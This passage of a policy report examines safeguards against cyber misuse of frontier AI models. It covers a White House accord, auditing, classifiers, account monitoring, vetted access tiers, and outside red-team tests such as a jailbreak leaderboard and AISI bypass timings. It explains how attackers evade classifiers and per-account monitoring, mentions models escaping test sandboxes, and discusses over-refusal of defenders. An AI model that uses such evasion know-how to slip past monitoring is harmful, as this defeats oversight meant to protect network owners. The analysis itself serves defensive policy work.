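Protect Democracy, a non-profit group, sued to obtain records about the framework (Allen, *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release*, 2026). A week later, Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026) asked the president to publish it. The administration was still refusing in early November, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* (2026).

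It makes sense to keep the benchmark's test questions secret, because developers could otherwise train their models to score well or badly on them, but that reason doesn't apply to the rules. The EU keeps developers' detailed reports confidential but publishes its expectations, so a company can know in advance what it has to show.

### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026 Trump and the leaders of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a two-page voluntary agreement. The companies were Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chipmaker NVIDIA (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). Meta had refused to sign the EU's Code of Practice, which is much longer and closely tied to a law with large fines.

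On the same day, Trump ordered federal agencies to use the term "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence", so its use in a federal document, such as NIST's October incident practices, does not imply that a system is smarter than people.

Companies that train and deploy the most advanced models should set up four layers of control. The accord describes them in general terms, so the last column gives examples of what each layer could involve for cyber misuse.

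| Layer | What companies agreed to | Possible use against cyber misuse |
|---|---|---|
| Internal controls | Monitor models' abilities and alignment during training and deployment, including cyber, biological and chemical risks | A classifier that scores whole sessions and alerts a reviewer |
| Internal team | Check that controls, monitoring and detection work and that the company fixes problems | A monthly sample of alerts, including ones that reviewers dismissed |
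| Outside auditor or evaluator | Assess independently whether the controls work | An attempt to carry out a simulated attack without triggering the classifier |
| Board committee | Oversee the other layers, receive their reports and ensure that the company fixes problems | A decision on whether to delay a release until the company has closed a bypass |

Banks and other large companies use similar layers to manage financial risk. The arrangement is useful because product managers may be reluctant to delay a launch over a cyber risk. If an outside tester finds a serious bypass, the report also goes to board members who are independent of the team that wants to release the model. The committee still needs someone who understands the finding, because a bypass that works once in a thousand attempts may sound harmless to people who don't know that an agent can make a thousand attempts overnight.

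Two parts of the accord concern cyber risk. One is a duty to monitor cyber risks, which is broad enough to include attacks by customers but specifies no particular safeguard. Under the other, companies should ensure that their models do not hack or access technical systems "in unintended ways". Mascellino connects this wording to incidents at Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI in which models got out of test environments. The wording more naturally refers to actions a model takes without instruction, and a company could satisfy that reading with better sandboxes while doing nothing new about misuse. Arguably, it also covers attacks by customers, since a developer never intends those.

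The accord creates no new legal requirements. Trump called it morally binding and told reporters that AI companies should police themselves. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) summarised the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." The companies also agreed to meet regularly to develop standards, and the accord leaves open the possibility that its measures will become law.

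State law could make some of these promises enforceable sooner. If a signatory writes the accord's outside audits into the framework it publishes under California's SB 53 and then skips them, the state's Attorney General could seek a penalty. The accord gives the federal government no comparable power.

### Who may audit the developers

The third layer depends on the quality of the outside auditor. Desai, the chief executive of the audit firm Schellman, points out that the accord does not specify who is qualified, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. Two developers could therefore keep the same promise with very different assessments.

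She gives the example of an evaluator that agrees to a narrow scope and then writes a favourable report. For cyber misuse, the evaluator might test whether a chatbot refuses to write malware but never give it access to a terminal. The report would be accurate, but a customer could easily mistake it for evidence that the company's coding agent is safe. The problem gets worse if the evaluator helped design the safeguards it is testing.

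Desai wants assessors to disclose commercial relationships before they start, use defined criteria, explain their methods, state in their reports what they left out, and accept independent review of their work. She suggests accreditation "where appropriate", and warns that very expensive assessments would exclude smaller developers.

Desai's firm, Schellman, would profit from such rules because it sells accredited AI audits, as a note above her article discloses. She also praises the joint certification from AIUC and the AICPA without mentioning that Schellman was the first auditor AIUC accredited. Her criticism of the accord is still correct, but her proposed remedies deserve more caution because strict accreditation rules could favour established audit firms over small groups of specialists who are better at attacking models. She partly acknowledges this when she writes that neither technical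 evaluators nor assurance professionals are automatically qualified to assess every part of an AI system.

The government's draft guidance, NIST AI 800-1, already included some criteria for red teams. It recommends choosing people who have relevant expertise, are independent of the developer and have no incentive to fail. It advises developers to give them a clear goal and a measure of success, compare their time and resources with those of a real attacker, and make the task easier if the attacker would have more. It also advises developers to consider waiving terms of service and legal liability so that the testers can work freely. The signatories could adopt these criteria at one of their regular meetings, without a new law or accreditation scheme.

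## How model developers apply safeguards: monitoring, blocking and vetted access

The EU's Code of Practice, California's SB 53 and the White House accord all let developers choose most of their own safeguards against cyber misuse. Anthropic and OpenAI have chosen similar ones. Both companies train their models to refuse requests for attacks, run automated checks that block some of what the training misses, and act against accounts that break their rules. Both also relax some restrictions for customers whose identity and purpose they have checked.

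### Thresholds for stronger safeguards

Developers reserve their strictest safeguards for their most capable models. A company's safety framework describes abilities that would make a model too dangerous to release without extra protection, and the company tests new models for those abilities. The Frontier Model Forum has compared its members' thresholds for cyber risk, including these:

| Company | What a model must be able to do to cross the threshold |
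|---|---|
| Anthropic | Greatly improve or automate sophisticated, destructive attacks, for example by finding unknown flaws or running large intrusions that are hard to detect |
| Google | Help with high-impact attacks enough to cause additional expected harm on a severe scale |
| Meta (first of three) | Break into a corporate-scale network that follows best practice, from start to finish |
| OpenAI, "High" | Automate whole attacks on reasonably well-protected targets, or automate finding and exploiting useful flaws |
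| OpenAI, "Critical" | Find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected critical systems without human help, or invent and carry out new kinds of attack when given only a general goal |

Google's threshold is the hardest of these for outsiders to check. Testers can observe whether a model broke into a network, but to estimate the extra harm, they must also judge who will use the model, what those users will attack and how well the victims will defend themselves.

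GPT-6.2 Astra, which broke into the UK's Zero Energy test network in all 12 runs, appears to meet OpenAI's High level. It may also meet the Critical level, depending on whether a network without a security team counts as well protected and whether the model's methods were new. The result fits Meta's wording quite closely if Zero Energy is large enough. The forum acknowledges that there is little agreement on what "best practice" security means, so the same result could trigger stronger safeguards at one company but not another.

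Developers often test a model before adding safeguards, again afterwards, and once more close to release. The first round measures what the model can do, and the later ones measure how much of that customers can still use. The forum recommends using several kinds of test to decide whether a model has crossed a threshold, because one result is rarely enough.

### Refusal training

Developers start by showing the model examples of good answers, such as a refusal to explain how to build ransomware. People or another AI system then compare the answers the model gives to difficult requests, and further training rewards the better ones. For dual-use questions, some developers train the model to answer only the harmless part. For example, it might explain how a type of attack works and how to stop it, but not supply working attack code.

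According to the Frontier Model Forum, this training changes how the model behaves but leaves its underlying abilities intact, so a user who bypasses the training can still use them. Developers have also tried to remove dangerous knowledge from models, but the forum describes these methods as largely experimental.

The model also has to judge a request by what the user tells it. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 reports that the model refused malicious coding tasks about as often as other recent Claude models. But it accepted claims of authorisation that it could not verify somewhat more readily than Claude Opus 5 did, which suggests that refusals do not automatically improve with each new model. Accepting such claims was one of the weaknesses behind the 2025 espionage campaign, in which the attackers misstated their purpose.

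### Anthropic's classifiers: Fable and Mythos

Anthropic relies heavily on classifiers to control what the public can do with its most capable model. Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2, released on 9 November 2026, are the same underlying model (Anthropic, *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, 2026). Fable has strong cyber safeguards and is open to anyone, while organisations must apply to use Mythos, which has weaker ones.

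When one of Fable's classifiers detects a risky cyber request or an attempted bypass, it stops Fable from answering, and an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, answers instead. Anthropic designed the classifiers to cover exploit writing and other steps of an attack, including mapping a network and moving from one machine to the next.

*Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that blocked tasks include penetration testing. But since version 5.1, Fable has allowed users to look for weaknesses in source code. A programmer can therefore ask Fable to find a flaw in a program but not to write the code that exploits it. This is a reasonable place to draw the line, because anyone repairing software has to find the flaw first, while most repairs don't need a working attack.

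Anthropic has divided risky requests to its Opus and Sonnet models into two groups. Some tasks, such as developing ransomware or stealing data on a large scale, have almost no legitimate use and are blocked even for vetted customers. Others, such as exploiting a weakness, are also part of legitimate security work, so Anthropic blocks them by default but can allow them for vetted customers.

Switching to Opus 4.8 serves honest users better than a refusal, but it also gives attackers an answer from a capable model, unless that model's own safeguards stop the request. Attackers have already misused Opus models. In Anthropic's pre-release tests of Fable 5, the classifiers prevented the model from making any progress on attack tasks. However, Anthropic had replaced the switch to Opus with an outright block for those tests, and nobody tried to evade the safeguards. The result shows that Fable itself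 contributed little, but the tests didn't measure how much help a determined customer could get from the whole product.

Anthropic also tells users whenever a switch happens. Honest users need to know why an answer is worse, but an attacker can use the same notice to find wording that the classifier misses.

Classifiers can improve quickly once a developer knows about a bypass. *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails* (Poireault, 2026) reports that Fable 5 returned after the June 2026 withdrawal with a new classifier that blocked the bypass behind the government's order in over 99 percent of cases. But an agent can try the same bypass many times. If a classifier blocked exactly 99 percent of attempts and each attempt were independent, someone who tried 100 times would have a 63 percent chance of getting through at least once. The developer would have a good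 chance of noticing the failed attempts, but only if it looked across multiple requests.

### Why most alarms are false

Attackers are probably a tiny share of a popular model's users, so even a very good classifier raises mostly false alarms. In a hypothetical example, customers run 1,000,000 sessions, of which 100 are malicious. The classifier catches 95 percent of the malicious sessions and wrongly flags 0.5 percent of the rest.

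In one million sessions that include 100 attacks, the classifier catches 95 attacks and misses five. It also wrongly flags 0.5 percent of the other 999,900 sessions, which adds about 5,000 false alarms. Just under 2 percent of its roughly 5,095 alarms are therefore correct.

If the developer closed an account after every alarm, about 98 percent of the closures would be of honest customers' accounts. Blocking a single request does much less damage, because an honest user loses a few minutes and may still get an answer from another model. A developer can therefore reasonably block requests automatically even when most blocks are mistakes.

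Human review is far more accurate but expensive. If the million sessions were one day's traffic and each review took ten minutes, reviewers would need about 849 hours a day, or full-time work for more than 100 people. They would find a real attack in about one in 54 alarms, and people who do this work for months tend to start dismissing alarms too quickly.

The developer can reduce the load by making the classifier more precise, or by running a slower, more accurate classifier on the flagged sessions.

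| Set-up | Alarms | Real attacks among them | Share correct | Attacks missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One classifier | 5,095 | 95 | 1.9% | 5 |
| The same classifier with a tenth of the false alarms | 595 | 95 | 16% | 5 |
| A second classifier that keeps 90% of the real attacks and 2% of the false alarms | About 185 | About 85 | 46% | About 15 |

The second classifier cuts the reviewers' work by 96 percent but lets about ten more attacks through. A developer could limit these additional misses by continuing to block everything the first classifier flags and using the second only to choose cases for human review.

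Fable's classifiers may raise more alarms than the one in the example. When Fable 5 launched in June, Anthropic reported that the classifiers replaced the model's answer in less than 5 percent of sessions, or fewer than 50,000 in a million. This figure also includes requests about biology and chemistry and attempts to copy the model's abilities. Pogorelec writes that Fable 5.2 had about 60 percent fewer cyber blocks than Fable 5.1 in early testing, and that Anthropic considers the safeguards just as robust.

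Anthropic uses "false positive" to mean a blocked request that the classifier was not meant to block. Fable's classifiers are meant to block penetration testing, so an authorised tester's blocked request would not count as a false positive. A classifier could therefore have very few false positives by this definition and still block a great deal of legitimate work.

### Monitoring accounts and suspending them

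Alarms are much more useful when reviewers count them by account. Suppose the million sessions come from 50,000 accounts with 20 sessions each, and five accounts produce all 100 malicious sessions. A reviewer checks only accounts with three or more alarms. Each attacker's account would have about 19 alarms, while an honest account would average 0.1. About seven honest accounts would reach three by chance, so the reviewer would check about 12 accounts, including the five attackers' accounts, instead of 5,095 alarms.

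In practice, false alarms are concentrated among certain users. A penetration tester may trigger the classifier in nearly every session, so the reviewer's list would fill up with security professionals, which is a practical reason to identify them in advance. Attackers can also spread out their work, as the group behind the 2025 espionage campaign did. If attackers used 100 accounts for one session each, no account would reach three alarms, and the developer would have to link the accounts in another way, such as through shared payment details or internet addresses.

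Monitoring of this kind requires the developer to keep records. Since the launch of Fable 5, Anthropic has kept all traffic on its Mythos-class models, which include Fable, for 30 days, even when customers reach the models through another company's platform. One reason it gives is that some attacks span many requests. The company says it logs every time an employee looks at the data, deletes it after 30 days in almost all cases, and does not train new models on it. Thirty days of records would cover the two weeks it took to detect the 2025 campaign, but investigators of an operation lasting several months might find records of only its final stage.

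*Cyber Verification Program*, a guide to Anthropic's vetted access, requires members to let Anthropic retain data but allows organisations with an existing exemption to use the programme internally without retention. Banks and hospitals can have good reasons to keep data from a supplier, but the exemption weakens monitoring of people with unusually powerful tools. Anthropic is preparing an alternative in which eligible organisations store the records in cloud systems they control.

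When Anthropic suspects a violation, it can warn the customer, slow or limit their use, or suspend or terminate their access. Under its usage policy, a blocked request does not by itself mean that a customer has broken the rules. OpenAI's systems may slow a request or send it to another model. Measures short of suspension give a developer time to investigate without cutting off an honest customer, but an attacker who is warned may move to another account.

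### Vetted access at Anthropic

In April 2026, OpenAI began to focus less on restricting what its models could do and more on checking who used their most sensitive functions, according to Axios's *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users* (2026). Axios contrasted this with Anthropic's approach, but the two approaches have since become more alike. In October, Anthropic expanded its own programme, which now has three tiers.

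| | Defense Access | Red Team Access | Specialized Access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Work it allows | Responding to attacks, analysing malware, confirming weaknesses | Authorised penetration tests; writing exploits and attack tools | Authorised tests of critical systems such as power grids |
| Who can apply | Organisations and individuals | Organisations | Organisations |
| Approved users | No default limit | Up to 75 | Up to 25 |
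| Target for a decision | Two days | Two weeks, currently longer | None; Anthropic reviews applications with the US government |

All three tiers include Mythos, and the safeguards vary by tier. Some activities remain prohibited in every tier, such as extortion, denial-of-service attacks and mass data destruction.

An individual must show a government photo ID and may have to take a live selfie. An organisation gives its legal name, address and registration number. For Red Team Access, a penetration-testing firm also needs evidence of real security work, such as a recognised accreditation or recent public credit for finding a software flaw. A small firm without such evidence can instead show at least a year of registration, public information about its services, two certified testers and a recent report, contract summary or client reference.

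In-house and government teams must confirm that someone with authority over the target systems approves each test in advance. This requirement comes closer than most to establishing whether the network's owner agreed, which an agent cannot determine. But the teams confirm only their general practice, and the application does not require them to submit approvals for future tests, so Anthropic relies on them to obtain those approvals.

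Anthropic also sets rules for members' own security. Defense Access requires members to use multi-factor authentication and replace API keys at least every seven days, and it will ban long-lived keys from 15 December. The criminals linked to ShinyHunters ran attacks for about three weeks with one stolen key, which would have stopped working within a week under the seven-day rule. Red Team Access adds background checks, company-controlled devices and limits on outgoing network traffic.

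The programme has an effective way to limit the number of users. If an organisation with Red Team or Specialized Access on Anthropic's developer console exceeds its limit, all its workspaces lose the extra access until it removes enough users. An auditor could easily check this control by adding one user over the limit.

### Vetted access at OpenAI

OpenAI's Trusted Access for Cyber programme is now called Daybreak and has two tiers, Blue and Red. Individuals go through government ID and other identity checks, according to Biometric Update's *OpenAI requires hardware-backed passkeys for trusted cyber access*. OpenAI also weighs the intended use and other risks, and approval is not automatic.

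A customer's tier determines which models refuse fewer requests. OpenAI says in guidance updated in November 2026 that Blue reduces refusals on GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna but leaves the standard safeguards on its more capable Astra model. A customer needs Red to get fewer refusals on Astra. GPT-6 Cyber, a specialised model, requires separate approval, and the customer's requests must come from an internet address on an approved list. Someone who stole a login for that model would also need to send their requests through the customer's network.

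Since October, individual members have had to connect a small device, called a physical security key, when they sign in. They can lose their approval if they remove the key or switch off the extra account protection. This rule is almost as important as the identity check, because vetting is much less useful if a criminal can steal a vetted member's password.

OpenAI found a technical fault in its verification process, removed access from the affected individual Blue accounts and invited their owners to apply again. It has not said whether the fault gave access to anyone who should have failed verification. An auditor would want to know how many accounts were affected and what their owners had done before losing access.

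In OpenAI's programming interface, approved customers get the standard safeguards unless their software explicitly asks for Daybreak. This is a sensible default because it lets an organisation have approval without exposing all its employees and products to a less restricted model. Some safeguards remain after approval, and requests that seem offensive or too ambiguous may still fail.

### Limits on tools and products

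A developer can also let customers use a powerful model without letting them give it whatever instructions they like. Pogorelec reports that any business with a Claude Enterprise subscription can use Mythos 5.2 through Claude Security without being vetted. The product scans source code for weaknesses, monitors the code for changes and tracks repairs. A customer could still scan someone else's published code, but would not have a terminal from which to attack a network.

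Anthropic applies the same idea to companies that build on its models. By default, vetted access covers only work on the customer's own systems, along with independent research such as looking for flaws under a company's reward scheme. Serving clients requires a separate approval for each service or product. Anthropic accepts applications for two kinds:

- services in which the vetted firm's staff operate Claude and clients receive only finished work that the staff have reviewed
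- defensive products whose users cannot direct the model or see its raw output

It does not yet accept products that let customers instruct the model themselves, so Millrace, the invented coding-agent vendor, could not get vetted access for its own staff and pass it on to everyone who buys its agent. Anthropic does have a process for users of other companies' platforms to apply for themselves. If Millrace's platform qualified, a penetration tester could get approval in their own name, and the vetting would apply to the person instructing the model.

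The developer has far less control when vetted customers run the agent on their own computers. Anthropic requires Red Team members to control outgoing traffic, but the members set and maintain those controls themselves. Requiring a log of blocked connections at each renewal would be a modest addition that gives Anthropic some evidence that the controls work.

### Defenders whom the safeguards block

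Safeguards can hinder the people who protect networks. Anthropic's generally available models "block most cyber work", according to the company's *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (2026). A security team at a law-abiding company usually can't switch to a stolen account or a model with weaker safeguards, as attackers can.

Helton's *I'm Sorry Dave, This Request Triggered Restrictions On Violative Cyber Content* describes a typical case. Claude Code refused a security task and displayed a link to the vetting form, and Anthropic approved the application a few days later. The error message also suggested switching to an older model if the refusals continued, presumably because its safeguards were less strict, but an attacker could follow the same suggestion.

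Developers can reply that a delay of a few days is justified to keep powerful attack tools from criminals, and that code review and routine repairs need no approval. This is persuasive for planned work, but less so for a hospital that discovers ransomware on a Friday night and needs help analysing it, since the target for a decision is two days even in the fastest tier. Hospitals and similar organisations would benefit from applying before they need access. Developers could also offer a short emergency approval to organisations whose identity they can confirm quickly, with a full review afterwards.

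Vetting also favours established firms. A talented tester who has just started a business may lack the evidence required for Red Team Access, and individuals can't apply for that tier. Daybreak is not available in every region. When someone fails OpenAI's identity check, support staff cannot override the decision or give details of the checks. Withholding these details makes it harder for attackers to learn how to pass, but honest applicants may never learn why they failed.

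When Anthropic released Fable 5, some security specialists warned that its safeguards might be too weak, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *New Fable 5 Is a "Mythos-Class" LLM Available to All, Anthropic Announces*. In the same month, Anthropic wrote in a post on vetted access that making safeguards both strong and precise is a major challenge. A developer can usually miss less misuse by blocking more legitimate work, or the reverse, but reducing both errors requires a better classifier or better information about the user, some of which vetting provides.

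### What vetted customers do with their access

A customer who passes an identity check may still misuse their access later. A tester at an approved firm might attack a former employer or sell a working exploit to criminals. Vetting could make such misuse harder to detect, because the developer has relaxed the classifiers for that person and expects attack commands from them.

Anthropic's rules on retention, user limits and serving clients partly address this objection. They also make monitoring easier, because a team of 75 people produces far fewer sessions than the general public and reviewers can look at a much larger share of them. Reviewers also know what the team said it would do. If a company applied for access to test its own payment system and then starts scanning a foreign ministry, the change should stand out even though both tasks involve the same tools.

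Anthropic limits access to the programme on Amazon Bedrock because the cloud platform does not yet support human review of automated safety flags. For now, only organisations with a data retention exemption can use the programme there. This exception is odd because it applies to customers whose data Anthropic does not keep, so ideally Anthropic would grant few exemptions.

Anthropic can also narrow or withdraw a member's access at any time. That threat should deter a firm whose business depends on penetration testing, particularly if the developer knows the firm's legal name, but it will do little to deter a spy with a convincing front company. Vetting mainly makes access harder for such an attacker to get and leaves records that may help investigators later.

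### Models that anyone can download

Safeguards that run on a developer's servers don't work on a downloaded model, and users can often train away its refusals. Attackers in Britain have already used cheap open models, and the best open models trail the leading closed ones on cyber tasks by less than a year.

Safeguards on closed models still help, because the strength of the models available to attackers matters. Delaying attackers' access to stronger models by several months gives defenders time to find and repair weaknesses with better tools than most attackers have. But the delay helps little if defenders are slow to install the resulting security updates.

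Blocking a task that an open model already does well inconveniences honest users and barely hinders a skilled attacker. Developers could therefore relax their safeguards on a task once open models can do it, and concentrate on what only their newest models can do. They would still want to block explicit requests for attacks, since many unskilled users will not bother to set up their own model.

### Building attacking agents for defenders

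The spread of capable open models supports the more ambitious argument that defenders should have agents built specifically to attack. Criminals will eventually have such agents whatever the leading developers do. An organisation can best find out which weaknesses an agent would exploit by running one against its own network first. On this view, developers who train their models to be bad at attacking, or who refuse nearly all attack requests, slow down the people most likely to obey the rules.

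There is some evidence for this. Brian Grinstead, an engineer at Mozilla, told Anthropic that each round of work with successive Claude models had left fewer and subtler bugs in Firefox. Pogorelec quotes Grinstead as saying that Mythos 5.2 roughly doubled the results of Mythos 5.1 on Mozilla's measures of how well a model finds weaknesses. An unnamed security firm reported that every other leading model it tested had missed one in six of the confirmed bugs that Mythos found. Anthropic published both statements to promote its model, but fewer bugs in a widely used browser would benefit the public.

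Finding a flaw helps a defender only if they can repair it. Mozilla has skilled engineers and can send updates to its users, but a small water company may depend on equipment whose manufacturer no longer exists. An attacking agent could give that company and a criminal the same long list of flaws. Attack tools also leak; the attackers in Britain used agent software built for authorised exercises.

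The argument is therefore strongest for agents that stay under some control. A developer could host the attacking agent, restrict it to networks the customer has proved it owns, and help the customer fix the vulnerabilities it finds. Vetted access already provides part of this. If developers instead released the agents for anyone to download, defenders could use them without applying for access, but attackers could use them too.

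### A common standard for vetted access

Giving defenders better or earlier access than other users is sometimes called differential access. Each developer currently decides separately who qualifies, so a penetration-testing firm that wants both Mythos and GPT-6 Cyber has to pass two reviews with different evidence, tiers and security rules. A buyer or regulator can't assume that "Blue" and "Defense Access" require the same checks or unlock the same abilities just because the names sound similar.

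A shared standard could define a few tiers of access, the evidence required for each and the work each allows. A firm would prove its identity and qualifications once, and every participating developer could rely on the result. Small firms would benefit most, since they have the fewest staff to fill in forms. Auditors could check developers against the same criteria, and smaller developers could adopt a tested scheme instead of designing their own.

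A common scheme could help most to prevent misuse by requiring developers to tell each other when they withdraw a customer's access. Without such warnings, a customer whom Anthropic removes for attacking a third party's systems can apply to OpenAI the next day, and OpenAI may not know about the removal. The scheme would also need an appeals process, because otherwise an honest tester could lose access to every leading model through one company's mistake.

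Standardisation also has a risk. A criminal who deceived the shared verifier might gain access to several developers' models at once, whereas today they would have to deceive each company separately. Developers could reduce this risk by sharing the basic identity check but still deciding for themselves who can use the most dangerous functions.

Governments might also want control over the list. The US government already helps Anthropic review applications for Specialized Access. A national list could easily exclude foreign hospitals and researchers for reasons unrelated to misuse, and published criteria would make such exclusions easier to see and challenge.

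## How outside evaluators test cyber safeguards

Most of the evidence that cyber safeguards work comes from the developers that built them. Outside evaluators check this evidence by trying to misuse a model as an attacker would. They include government institutes, research groups and security researchers rewarded for each flaw they find. Their results vary widely between models, and two tests of the same model can lead to opposite conclusions.

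### Testing abilities and testing safeguards

A capability test measures what a model can do with as few limits as possible. The evaluator switches off safeguards, gives the model good tools and plenty of computing time, and records how far it gets. GPT-6.2 Astra broke into the Zero Energy network in such a test. In a safeguard test, the evaluator leaves the safeguards on, poses as a hostile customer, and measures how much forbidden help the model gives.

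Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5 share an underlying model, and Fable 5's classifiers pass cyber work to Claude Opus 4.8. Anthropic reported that Mythos 5 scored far ahead of Opus 4.8 on skills such as writing exploits. Fable 5 scored about the same as Opus 4.8. The Mythos 5 score shows what an attacker could gain by getting past Fable 5's safeguards, but not how hard that would be.

A capable model does not necessarily have strong safeguards. *State of Jailbreaks* (Davies, 2025) compared models' general ability with their resistance to bypasses and found that differences in ability accounted for only about 10 percent of the differences in resistance (R² = 0.097). Davies, who leads the red team at the UK's AI Security Institute, attributes improvements in resistance to developers' engineering work.

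Developers still need the capability test first, because they use it to decide how strong the safeguards have to be. If the test's budget is too small, it may understate the risk, and developers may make the safeguards too weak. MLex's *AI cyber risks may be understated by lower-budget tests, UK institute warns* (2026) reports the institute's view that "the most informative evaluations may be expensive".

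### Defining a failure

Before a safeguard test starts, someone has to decide which behaviour the safeguards should block. After restoring Fable 5 in July 2026, Anthropic published its own list:

| Group | Examples | What Fable 5's classifiers should do |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited use | Ransomware, denial of service, evading security software, removing stolen data | Block |
| High-risk dual use | Penetration testing, writing exploits, finding flaws that other models cannot find | Block until Anthropic can better limit access to trusted users |
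| Low-risk dual use | Scanning publicly reachable systems, finding flaws that other tools can find | Allow many requests, but block a large share as a safety margin |
| Benign use | Debugging, analysing logs, installing security updates | Allow |

Under this list, a tester has found a serious failure if they get Fable to move from a stranger's public server to the next one, but not if they only get it to scan that server.

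The dispute over Fable 5 in June arose partly from the lack of such a definition. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), Amazon researchers got the model to identify several software flaws and, in one case, to write code demonstrating how to exploit one. Anthropic then found that many weaker models could identify the same flaws, and that every model it tried could produce the same demonstration. It described the work as routine and defensive. That description is convincing for finding the flaws but less so for the demonstration, since Anthropic's later list classes writing exploits as high-risk.

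Anthropic's draft scale rates safeguard bypasses from 0 to 4 based on four things: how far the bypass takes an attacker beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it works for, how much effort it needs, and how easily an attacker could learn it. If the bypass adds nothing to existing tools, it rates 0 whatever the other scores. Anthropic gives the example of someone tricking a model into finding Log4Shell, a severe flaw that became public in December 2021. The bypass would have been serious just before then, but it would rate 0 today because every scanner detects the flaw. Evaluators therefore need to record what other tools could do on the day of the test.

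The results also depend on who writes the malicious requests used in the test. When the AI Security Institute tested GPT-5.5, OpenAI supplied them. That avoids arguments about whether OpenAI meant to block them, but a developer could leave out requests that its safeguards handle badly.

### How one test worked

FAR.AI, a non-profit research group in Berkeley, ran one of the most detailed public comparisons in June and July 2026. As Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026), in *AI Security Leaderboard*, describe it, the test had these steps:

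1. They assembled 360 harmful requests, including 72 about cyberattacks. The others concerned chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and explosive threats.
2. They collected 67 building blocks from known bypasses and combined them into 1,500 attack templates, each of which could carry any of the requests. Software chose 1,000 templates largely at random, and one experienced red-teamer designed the other 500.
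3. They tried each template on a few requests and kept only the promising ones for the full set.
4. They called a template a universal bypass if it worked on more than 75 percent of the requests in at least one subject area.

For half of the requests, outside specialists checked that the harm did not depend on the user's stated purpose. This makes scoring much less ambiguous, because nobody has to guess whether a user is honest. But the attackers in the 2025 espionage campaign asked for ordinary security tasks and lied about their purpose. A request to list the services running on a server would not have passed that check, so the test provides little evidence about whether the safeguards would catch attackers who work that way.

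Another AI model judged whether each answer gave real help. The team checked 600 of these judgments by hand and agreed with 89 percent. The judge rarely counted a harmless answer as a success, but it missed 23.6 percent of real successes overall and 11.4 percent of those on cyber topics. A cyber bypass that worked 80 percent of the time would score about 71 percent and fall below the threshold, so the published counts are probably somewhat low.

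| Model | Universal bypasses among 1,000 random templates | Universal bypasses among 500 expert templates | Estimated cost of finding one by random search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | More than $14,000 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | More than $14,000 |

These figures cover all the subject areas. For cyber requests alone, a universal bypass of Grok 4.5 cost $24, according to FAR.AI's summary, *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026). The costs are for an attacker who already has FAR.AI's software, so they are more useful for comparing models than for estimating what a criminal would pay.

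FAR.AI has proposed a minimum standard based on the test, under which a model should resist easily found bypasses that other developers already know how to stop. It suggests that governments could require the models they buy to meet this standard. A buyer could check compliance with it far more easily than with AIUC-1's one sentence about guardrails. FAR.AI says that passing is "not a certificate of safety".

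### Counting wrongly refused requests

Evaluators need to test safeguards with both attacks and legitimate requests that resemble attacks, such as an administrator asking for help confirming that an update fixed a flaw. A model that refused every request would get a perfect score on a test made up only of attacks. Reporting how often the model assists with attacks and how often it refuses legitimate requests shows whether a developer improved its safeguards or just made them stricter.

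Anthropic's results for Claude Sonnet 5 show why the refusal rates for malicious and legitimate requests both matter. On cyber tasks in Claude Code, Anthropic found that the model refused malicious requests much more reliably than Sonnet 4.6 did, but also refused more legitimate ones. A customer who saw only the first result would miss this drawback.

When Anthropic repaired Fable 5, it added a classifier to stop Amazon's technique. Anthropic acknowledged that the classifier also flagged more harmless coding and debugging requests, but did not state how many more. An outside evaluator could have measured the increase by running the same few thousand legitimate requests through the old and new classifiers.

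A retest should also include new attacks. The new classifier's success rate of over 99 percent applies only to the technique in Amazon's report, and a classifier trained to recognise one technique may miss a similar one. The best retest would give the people who found the original flaw a few more days with the repaired product, since they already know where it was weak.

### Results from government testers and bug bounties

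The AI Security Institute often measures how long its specialists need to find a universal bypass. *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*, a UK government announcement, reports that this time rose from minutes to several hours between model generations, an improvement of about 40 times. Davies gives the increase as 10 minutes to 7 hours over six months. Every system the institute had tested was still vulnerable.

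The institute's result for GPT-5.5 is more directly about cyber misuse. Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* reports that the institute's experts found a universal bypass that worked on all the malicious cyber queries OpenAI supplied, and also in agentic settings, where the model takes many steps. The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) reports that the institute's red team got hacking tips from OpenAI's newest chatbot in about six hours, probably in the same test.

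Six hours of expert work is a real obstacle for a casual criminal, but a small one for a state-sponsored group that plans to use the bypass for months. The group would also have to avoid the developer's account monitoring. If an evaluation exempts testers from suspension, it measures how hard the model's safeguards are to bypass but not the risk of getting caught.

Fable 5 did much better before its release. In a public bug bounty, where a company pays people who find flaws, participants made about 100,000 attempts over roughly 1,000 hours. They found two bypasses that worked for particular tasks but no universal one, according to SC Media's *Mythos-level Fable model released to public*. ITPro's *Anthropic just launched Claude Fable 5, its first Mythos-class AI model* quotes Anthropic as saying that outside red-teaming organisations also failed to find a universal bypass. Comparing their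 work with the institute's six hours would require knowing how long they spent and what access they had.

Researchers from the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation at NIST tested Fable 5's safeguards before and after the June repair. Anthropic reports that they agreed both versions were "extraordinarily strong". This is weaker evidence than the bounty result, because Anthropic's announcement gives no numbers for the tests and reports the center's opinion secondhand. The opinion is still notable because the center is part of the same government that had imposed export controls on the model over a bypass of its safeguards.

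### What a clean result proves

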